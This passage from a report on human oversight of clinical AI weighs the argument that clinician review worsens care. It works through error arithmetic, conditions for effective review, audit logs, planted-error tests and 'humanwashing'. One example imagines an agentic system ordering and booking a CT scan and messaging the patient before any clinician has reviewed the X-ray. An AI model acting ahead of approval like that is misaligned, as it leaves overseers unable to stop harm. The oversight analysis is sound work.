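### The argument that review will worsen care

Some physicians and investors draw a more radical conclusion. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the August 2026 *JAMA* article mentioned earlier, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla argue roughly as follows:

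1. LLMs already match or beat licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians may lose skills by relying on it.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than humans and AI together, because people who try to correct it introduce errors.
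4. So as AI improves, "having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care".

They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, and maybe many, of these tasks by 2030. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), an interview with two of the four, describes their backgrounds. Emanuel is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Baker-Butler is a research fellow there. Vinod Khosla is a billionaire venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI. His son Neal runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that he says he founded to prove that AI could outperform humans at the cognitive work of medicine. Because the Khoslas could profit if health systems accepted the argument, its evidence should be checked closely, though their financial interest doesn't mean the logic is wrong.

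The third step is the controversial one. Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, each clearly right or wrong, and a clinician reviews them all. The clinician corrects half of the AI's errors but also wrongly overrules 1% of its correct outputs.

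| The AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 25 | about 100 | about 125 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | about 100 | about 105 |

When the AI's error rate is 2%, the review barely reduces the number of errors. At 0.5%, the review more than doubles it. The clinician is equally careful in both cases, but at the lower rate there are fewer errors to catch and about as many correct outputs that the clinician could wrongly change.

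More generally, let N be the number of outputs, e the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and w the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Then:

Errors after review = N × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w]

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more than they add, so e must be greater than w / (w + c). In the example, the threshold is 0.01 / 0.51, or about 1.96%.

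Emanuel and his colleagues are right that review can make an accurate system worse, but the result depends on how often reviewers wrongly intervene as well as on how accurate the AI is. If the clinician wrongly overruled only 0.1% of correct outputs, review would cut the errors of the system with a 0.5% error rate from 50 to about 35 per 10,000 outputs. For review to improve on an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, a clinician who catches half of its errors would have to wrongly overrule fewer than about one in 2,000 correct outputs. A tired doctor who reads every output may not manage that, but a doctor who intervenes only when something is plainly wrong, such as a prescription for a drug to which the patient is allergic, might.

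The third step therefore doesn't always hold. A reviewer who is worse than the AI overall can still improve its results by using information the AI lacks, like the observer in Meehl's example who knows that the man has broken his leg.

The mammography experiment gives a rough idea of how real reviewers might do. A reviewer who accepted every AI suggestion for the 40 test images would have graded 28 correctly. At the rates Dratsch and colleagues report, the inexperienced radiologists would grade about 25 correctly and the very experienced ones between 28 and 29. On these figures, inexperienced reviewers made a rather poor system's results worse, and very experienced ones hardly improved them. However, those rates come from an artificial test, and a grade that is one step off may not harm the patient.

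### What the count leaves out

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. With the 0.5% system, review removes 25 errors and adds about 100. Patients are still better off if the errors removed are, on average, more than four times as harmful as those added. This could happen if clinicians mostly catch dangerous doses and mostly add unnecessary blood tests. But the errors removed could also be less harmful than those added, since the worst errors may look the most plausible and be missed.

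The reviewer's rates will probably also change as the AI improves. A better system makes fewer obvious mistakes, so those that remain may be harder to catch. A doctor who has seen 500 correct outputs in a row may stop checking, which would lower c. But the doctor would also overrule fewer correct outputs, which would lower w.

An AI system can also repeat the same error. Suppose the 50 errors made by the system with a 0.5% error rate all concern patients with one rare kidney disease. These patients would repeatedly get the wrong treatment, whereas a human reviewer's mistakes would probably be spread across many kinds of patients. If one doctor notices the pattern and reports it, the developer may be able to fix all future cases, a benefit that a count of errors in 10,000 outputs doesn't measure. But doctors can use a flawed system for a long time without noticing the flaw, as happened with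 the Epic Sepsis Model.

Review also takes time that clinicians could spend with patients. Reviewing 10,000 outputs at two minutes each would take 333 hours. Some decisions, such as whether to feed the woman with anorexia against her will, have no agreed right answer, so nobody can count the errors. People may still want a clinician to make these decisions because somebody has to answer to the patient.

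### Simulated cases and real patients

Several critics object that the evidence for the first step of the *JAMA* argument is too weak. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about AI in medicine, commented that the studies behind it weren't based on real-world medicine, so the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven". Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, adds that over decades of work on the quality of healthcare, hospitals have often improved something easy to measure, such as how closely doctors follow a guideline, without making patients healthier.

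Ranji, a physician, cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics. Using an LLM for decision support improved clinicians' documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans, but did not affect how often treatment failed. This is a strong reason not to judge AI by documentation or test scores. But the trial studied clinicians who used AI, not AI on its own, so the result should caution supporters of assisted care as much as supporters of autonomous AI.

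The same objection applies to much of the evidence against autonomous AI. The studies by Qazi and colleagues and by Spitzer and colleagues used written cases, so nobody's health depended on the answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that large trials have measured the benefits of AI assistance, while the evidence of its harms comes mostly from small or weakly designed studies. Researchers usually plan trials to detect benefits, so the lack of strong evidence of harm doesn't show that AI assistance is safe.

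Emanuel accepts that few studies have taken place in real clinics. He says they are hard to run because there are no clear rules for regulation, liability and payment. One exception, on a narrow task, is a trial with 900 diabetic patients, in which an autonomous retinal screening system detected 87.2% of those with retinal disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Utah's prescription trial may provide evidence on another routine task. To test the *JAMA* argument properly, researchers would have to compare AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together on similar patients, and track the patients' outcomes.

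### Is medicine more than cognitive tasks?

The American Medical Association disagrees with the article about what counts as medicine. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine, which he called an art. He also doubted that anyone in an emergency department with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them.

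Whyte's reply limits what follows from the *JAMA* article's claim but doesn't refute it, because the claim is only about cognitive tasks. Even if a system chose the right tests and drugs more often than a doctor, someone would still have to examine the patient, calm a frightened relative and find out why the last prescription went unfilled. But a nurse could do some of that work, as Prasad suggests, and a patient with chest pain might prefer the LLM if it were clearly more likely to save her life. The association also has an interest in the answer because it represents doctors.

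### How a recommendation changes the reviewer's position

In *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, a philosopher at a medical school, argues that an AI recommendation has already framed the case and ranked the possibilities by the time a physician judges it. The physician therefore isn't making an independent judgement with one extra piece of information, as both sides tend to assume. The recommendation often also comes with the hospital's approval, so physicians have to justify disagreeing with it but not agreeing with it.

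If a patient is harmed, a doctor who followed the AI can also share the blame with the hospital and the company, while a decision to reject the AI may look reckless. The experiments with mock jurors described earlier partly support this argument, since jurors were harder on a radiologist who had missed something when the AI had found it.

The pressure to agree that de Melo-Martín describes also affects the calculation. Suppose it makes the clinician intervene half as often, so that she catches a quarter of the AI's errors instead of half and wrongly overrules 0.5% of its correct outputs instead of 1%. With the 2% system, 199 errors would remain after review, compared with 198 without the pressure and 200 with no review at all. With the 0.5% system, the pressure would reduce the errors after review from about 125 to about 87, because she would wrongly overrule fewer correct outputs. As the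 clinician defers more, the results get closer to those of the AI alone, and the hospital gets less for the hours it pays her to review them.

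## What would make human oversight effective?

A clinician can improve on an AI system's output only if she can notice its errors and act on them. In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that involving a clinician doesn't by itself ensure this. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their four conditions. The clinician must know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge its recommendations, and be able to intervene in practice.

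### How each condition can fail

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, and a radiologist has to approve each result.

A radiologist may not know the tool's weaknesses. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes an X-ray algorithm that worked well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's physical environment instead of signs of illness. A radiologist elsewhere could hardly have discovered that from one X-ray, and the manual might not have helped. Of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020, fewer than 5% came with information about the racial make-up of their data.

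A clinician who has the authority to overrule an AI tool may find it hard to use in practice. If agreeing with the tool takes one click and disagreeing requires a written justification that takes two minutes, ten disagreements add 20 minutes to her work. A hospital could reduce this imbalance by asking for a short reason in a random selection of cases, whether or not she agreed with the tool.

The radiologist may also notice an error too late to stop it. This is a particular risk with agentic AI, which carries out several steps by itself. It might order a CT scan, book it and message the patient before anyone has looked at the X-ray. If the radiologist learned of a needless scan from a summary at the end of the day, she couldn't undo the radiation. According to *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, clinicians may need to know what such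 a system has already done, what it intends to do next and when to stop it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about the phrase "in the loop". A friend who is kept in the loop hears what is going on, but nobody normally expects the friend to act on it.

Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee a good review, so they are better understood as a minimum. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a course on LLMs and were free to ignore the recommendations, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. According to Duke Health, van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to plan for these conditions at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it, instead of relying on each clinician's vigilance. The hospital could refuse to buy the X-ray tool without test results from its own X-ray machines, and decide in advance who may switch the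 tool off.

### What a radiologist can do in 48 seconds

Time is the easiest condition to check with arithmetic. If the radiologist has to approve 300 outputs in a four-hour session, she has 48 seconds for each. In that time she has to open the image, check that it belongs to the right patient, compare it with earlier X-rays, form a view and sign. If 15 outputs look doubtful and she spends five minutes on each, she has about 35 seconds for each of the other 285, including any that are wrong but don't look doubtful.

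If a proper check takes three minutes, a radiologist can do 80 in a session. The hospital then needs nearly four radiologists instead of one, or it has to let some results through without a full review. The second option is less risky if the tool can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested a system called Decision2Care on the records of 546 emergency admissions, and it diagnosed 86.5% correctly. In the 49.3% of admissions where it was most confident, it was right 98.5% of the time. On these figures, about 70 of its roughly 74 wrong diagnoses were in the less confident half. Doctors who reviewed only that half would have about twice as long for each case, but about four wrong diagnoses would go unreviewed.

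Those four might be the worst ones, since a hurried reviewer is likely to accept a confident error. The system's confidence might also be less reliable at a hospital with different patients. Still, the Swedish breast screening trial described earlier divided radiologists' time by risk in much the same way, and the radiologists found more cancers with less reading. The trial compared the whole arrangement with standard screening, so it can't show how much the division of time contributed, but it is the best evidence from real care that reviewers don't have to give every output equal attention.

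How much review a task needs also depends on the consequences of an error. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends that hospitals check some administrative tasks only after they are done, and reserve stronger checks in advance for diagnosis and treatment.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different standard in 2018, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They were responding to a debate about autonomous weapons, in which many people demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it. In their view a system is under such control if it meets two conditions:

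1. Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
2. Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also recognises that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

The pneumonia algorithm failed on tracking. Doctors want to base treatment on the condition of the patient's lungs, but the algorithm also responded to which hospital had taken the X-ray, so the same lungs could get a different score at another hospital. A hospital can test for this by changing things that shouldn't matter, such as the X-ray machine, and checking whether the output changes.

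Tracking also raises the question of whose reasons count. A manager may want few false alarms so that the department can keep up, while a patient with a cough mainly wants any pneumonia to be found. The tool can't fully satisfy both, so somebody has to decide which reasons its threshold should reflect.

Each person involved may meet at most half of the tracing condition. The developer's engineer understands the algorithm but has never heard of this hospital. The radiologist knows that people will blame her for a missed pneumonia, but she doesn't know that the tool is less reliable on her department's machines. The manager who signed the contract may understand neither the tool nor their own responsibility for it. The hospital could solve this by appointing one senior radiologist to study the tool's results on local X-rays, giving her the power to withdraw it, and making clear that she will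 answer for its performance.

That radiologist wouldn't have to see every image. A retinal screening algorithm that works without case-by-case approval could therefore be under meaningful human control, while the X-ray tool might not be, even though a radiologist approves each of its results. The four conditions and the philosophical standard complement each other, since the conditions are mostly about the reviewer's situation and tracking is about the tool. A well-rested expert with plenty of time may still be reviewing a tool that responds to the wrong things. Neither tracking nor tracing has a numerical threshold, so people can disagree about how much understanding is enough.

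### Testing systems for the clinicians they will really have

Nicholson Price, the law professor who co-wrote the liability analysis described earlier, doubts that most clinicians can do what regulators expect of them. Michigan Law reports that he describes them as often unavailable, ineffective or both. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, he calls for performance standards that allow for differences among the people in the loop and the situations they face. In practice, this would mean testing the clinician and the AI together. A developer could test the X-ray tool with a specialist in a quiet room, with a junior doctor at the end of a night shift, and with hardly any review. If the results were good only in the quiet room, a hospital without specialists would know not to rely on them.

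In the short term, Price recommends that where clinicians stay in the loop, hospitals give them a clear and limited role, with training and continued monitoring. For example, a clinician can quickly check that an X-ray belongs to the right patient and that the tool hasn't missed anything urgent, but can't make sure the AI is safe in the same amount of time.

In the longer term, he wants regulators to test medical AI as an independent tool that can work where there is little medical expertise. According to The Regulatory Review, developers would have to show how a system performs with minimal oversight, and experts would later check random samples of its results. This would help clinics that have no radiologist to oversee the tool, and those clinics could gain the most from it.

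Spot checks can easily miss rare errors, though. If the tool is wrong in 0.5% of cases and experts check 200 results a month, they would find one error a month on average, and none in about 37% of months (0.995^200). A fault that affects only a small group of patients could go unnoticed for a long time unless the experts checked extra results from such groups. Price's proposal also leaves open who would explain a mistake to a patient whose X-ray no doctor had read.

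### Changing who decides and who pays

Abulibdeh and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet*, share Price's doubts about the lone reviewer but draw a different conclusion. They think better conditions for individual clinicians won't be enough, partly because a single, supposedly neutral reviewer can't see some harms. If the X-ray tool works badly for older women from one minority, who make up 1% of patients, the radiologist has little chance of noticing a pattern, because she will see only about three of them in a session of 300.

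Their first proposal is to treat the AI's recommendation as one opinion among several in a clinical discussion. Many hospitals already hold meetings where surgeons, oncologists and radiologists discuss cancer patients, and the recommendation could be considered there. This would make disagreement with the software normal, and the group could hear the recommendation after everyone had given a view. But six people discussing one patient for ten minutes use an hour of staff time, which may be reasonable before major surgery but is impractical for each of 300 X-rays.

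The second proposal would put communities in charge of governance, with the authority to suspend harmful systems. People who use a hospital may notice before its staff do that their neighbours keep being sent home with untreated pneumonia. The power to suspend a system also gives them more influence than a seat on an advisory committee. But suspending a tool can also harm patients. If the X-ray tool finds 50 extra cases a year but misses 10 in one group that doctors would have caught, suspending it protects those 10 patients but means the 50 extra cases are missed. The community's representatives would need access to the figures, and might do better to suspend the tool only for the group it fails.

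Individual patients could have some of this power too. Yu (2026) argues in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* that a patient's ability to question an AI recommendation and ask for a human review can itself be a safety mechanism. For example, a patient may know that she never took a drug listed in her record. Yu also points out that a right to refuse AI is only meaningful if there is a reasonable alternative. A patient in a clinic with no radiologist may have to accept the tool or go without a result.

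The third proposal is to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI, along the lines of the enterprise liability discussed earlier. Of the three, it bears most directly on the 48 seconds, because a hospital that has to pay for every pneumonia its radiologists miss under those conditions has a reason to give them more time.

Abulibdeh and colleagues add that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that oversight requiring constant human attention is unrealistic and may even increase risk. Price would agree, but he proposes AI that needs less supervision, while they propose more supervision by institutions and communities. These aims are compatible. A village clinic could use a tool that regulators have tested for use without a doctor, with a local board monitoring it and able to stop its use.

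### Dividing oversight into layers

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for oversight in any high-risk field. It grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They define oversight as deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. They consider it effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an approval that changes nothing doesn't count.

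They also divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects or stops single outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's report. In the systemic layer, people watch results over weeks and may retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, someone enforces laws and contracts. One of their examples is a tool for detecting bleeding on head scans. Radiologists or emergency doctors use it to make decisions, a senior radiologist audits those decisions, and a safety officer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change.

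The framework is useful because it stops a hospital from asking one person to do everything. The doctor who reads a scan at 3 a.m. can help that patient, while the safety officer can check the records to see whether the tool has missed more bleeds since the hospital changed scanners. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, as in the moral crumple zone. However, nobody has yet shown that hospitals that adopt their framework harm fewer patients.

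### Records that let someone check later

The systemic layer depends on records. They should show at least what the AI recommended, which software version was running, what the clinician saw, what she decided, how long she took and, if she overruled the software, why. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a prostate scan tool that rules out cancer by itself in clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a radiologist. A user who thinks the image is poor, or that the result doesn't match it, should also send the case to a radiologist and record the reason.

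Recording why the AI made a recommendation is harder, because an LLM's written explanation can be misleading. Bao and colleagues designed Decision2Care to avoid this problem. At each step, it records a probability for every option, such as each possible diagnosis or ordering a test. One patient had pain in the upper abdomen. From the patient's history alone, the system gave a 89% probability to an inflamed gallbladder, even though surgeons had already removed the gallbladder, and 5% to a blood clot in the lung. The probability of a clot rose to 45% after a scan of the abdomen and 96% after a scan of the chest. An auditor can see that the system started with an impossible diagnosis and which test led it to the right one.

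Because the system takes about two seconds per case, the auditor can also remove a result and run the case again. When Bao and colleagues left out two blood tests for pancreatitis, accuracy in patients with that disease fell by 54 percentage points, while leaving out the scans made no difference. They traced each of the four confident errors to one imaging report. A hospital could then check whether the report was wrong or the system had given it too much weight. This work used only past records, and Bao and colleagues call for trials on new patients. The stored probabilities show which result changed the system's answer, but no doctor has yet used them to prevent a mistake.

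Detailed logs can also be unfair to clinicians. A lawyer may find from the log that a radiologist approved a fatal mistake after four seconds, but not that the hospital had given her 300 outputs to review that afternoon. Logs should therefore record workload, so that they provide evidence against the hospital as well.

### What a hospital would measure

Hospitals often start assessing oversight with the override rate, the share of outputs that clinicians reject, because software records it automatically. By itself, the rate is weak evidence of whether oversight is effective. The table shows two imaginary departments, each with an override rate of 3%.

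| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI errors before review | 40 | 40 |
| Outputs overruled | 30 | 30 |
| Errors caught and corrected | 25 | 5 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overruled | 5 | 25 |
| Errors after review | 20 | 60 |

Suppose clinicians' review of an AI tool's outputs halves the number of errors in department A and raises it by half in department B. To tell whether review is helping, a hospital has to know which outputs were wrong, including the ones clinicians accepted. It can wait to see what happens to the patients, or ask a second expert to read a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's result or the first decision. Before launch, it can also run the tool silently, without showing clinicians the results, to measure how often it is wrong without review. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*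 lists silent running as a separate way of gathering evidence.

Good systems make few errors, so a random sample may contain too few to show how well reviewers catch them. With an error rate of 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 outputs would contain about five. One remedy is to plant errors, as airports do to test baggage screeners. Screening software sometimes inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener spots it. *From model failure to system harm* recommends testing how clinicians respond to incorrect AI advice and what they do when the advice is missing. The second test would show whether they are losing the ability to work without AI advice.

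In the X-ray department, six planted errors per session would add about five minutes of work. The software would have to reveal each one as soon as the radiologist signed, before the result could reach a patient. After 50 planted errors, a department that had caught 30 could estimate its catch rate at 60%, give or take about 13 percentage points. That figure might overstate how many real errors reviewers catch, because people find things more easily when they are common. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

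Time per case is mainly useful for spotting reviews that were too short. A three-second approval can't have involved much review, but ten minutes may reflect careful thought or a phone call. The hospital should also break down each measure by patient group and check for effects on later stages of care. For example, a tool that finds more suspected pneumonias may delay other patients by adding to the scanner's waiting list.

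Measurements help only if someone acts on them. *From model failure to system harm* suggests deciding in advance what to do if, for instance, delays become too long. The hospital might change the threshold, add staff, use the tool for fewer patients or withdraw it. It could also plan changes to review, such as cutting the number of outputs per session whenever the catch rate falls below half. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, since a radiologist could meet it by rejecting a few correct results each day. Choosing trigger points is still mostly guesswork. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, concludes that researchers still need to establish which measurements should prompt action and how to measure over-reliance.

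### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Few remedies have been properly tested. One that has is showing clinicians how likely each AI answer is to be correct, which raised physicians' scores in the preprint on behavioural nudges mentioned earlier.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. They weren't doctors and nobody's health was at stake, but the result suggests that hospitals shouldn't choose a review screen based on which one staff like.

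Both remedies take effect while someone is deciding. There is less evidence for institutional remedies. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, found that none of the reports it covered empirically evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error. Claims that community boards or institutional liability would make AI safer therefore rest on argument for now.

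### Does nominal oversight only reassure the public?

Some critics think that human oversight often exists mainly to make people trust AI. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. They cite the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that governments rely on people to oversee algorithms without evidence that people can do it. He thinks such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid accountability for the harm. Organisations also have a legal motive to involve a person, because some European rights apply only to decisions made solely by a computer.

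In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two imaginary short-staffed hospitals that use the same AI tool, DocBot, to plan treatment. One fully automates the plans. If the other has a doctor approve each plan but the doctor never changes one, patients get the same treatment in both hospitals, and those in the second probably feel safer.

The public does seem to want this kind of reassurance. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, studied 6,514 posts about healthcare AI from medical communities on Reddit. Human oversight was the most common concern, at 31.6% of posts, and some people were willing to accept AI with safeguards such as human oversight. Reddit users aren't typical patients, and an LLM sorted most of the posts, but the result fits the polls described earlier. A hospital that advertises a doctor's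 review is offering what many patients ask for, whether or not the review is effective.

The charge is fair when a hospital can't say what its reviewers achieve. It isn't true of all oversight, because experienced readers in some of the experiments described earlier resisted wrong advice. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. A hospital could truthfully tell patients that a doctor checks every X-ray. If it also published that its radiologists had caught 30 of 50 planted errors and had 48 seconds for each image, patients might feel less reassured, but they would know how effective the check was.
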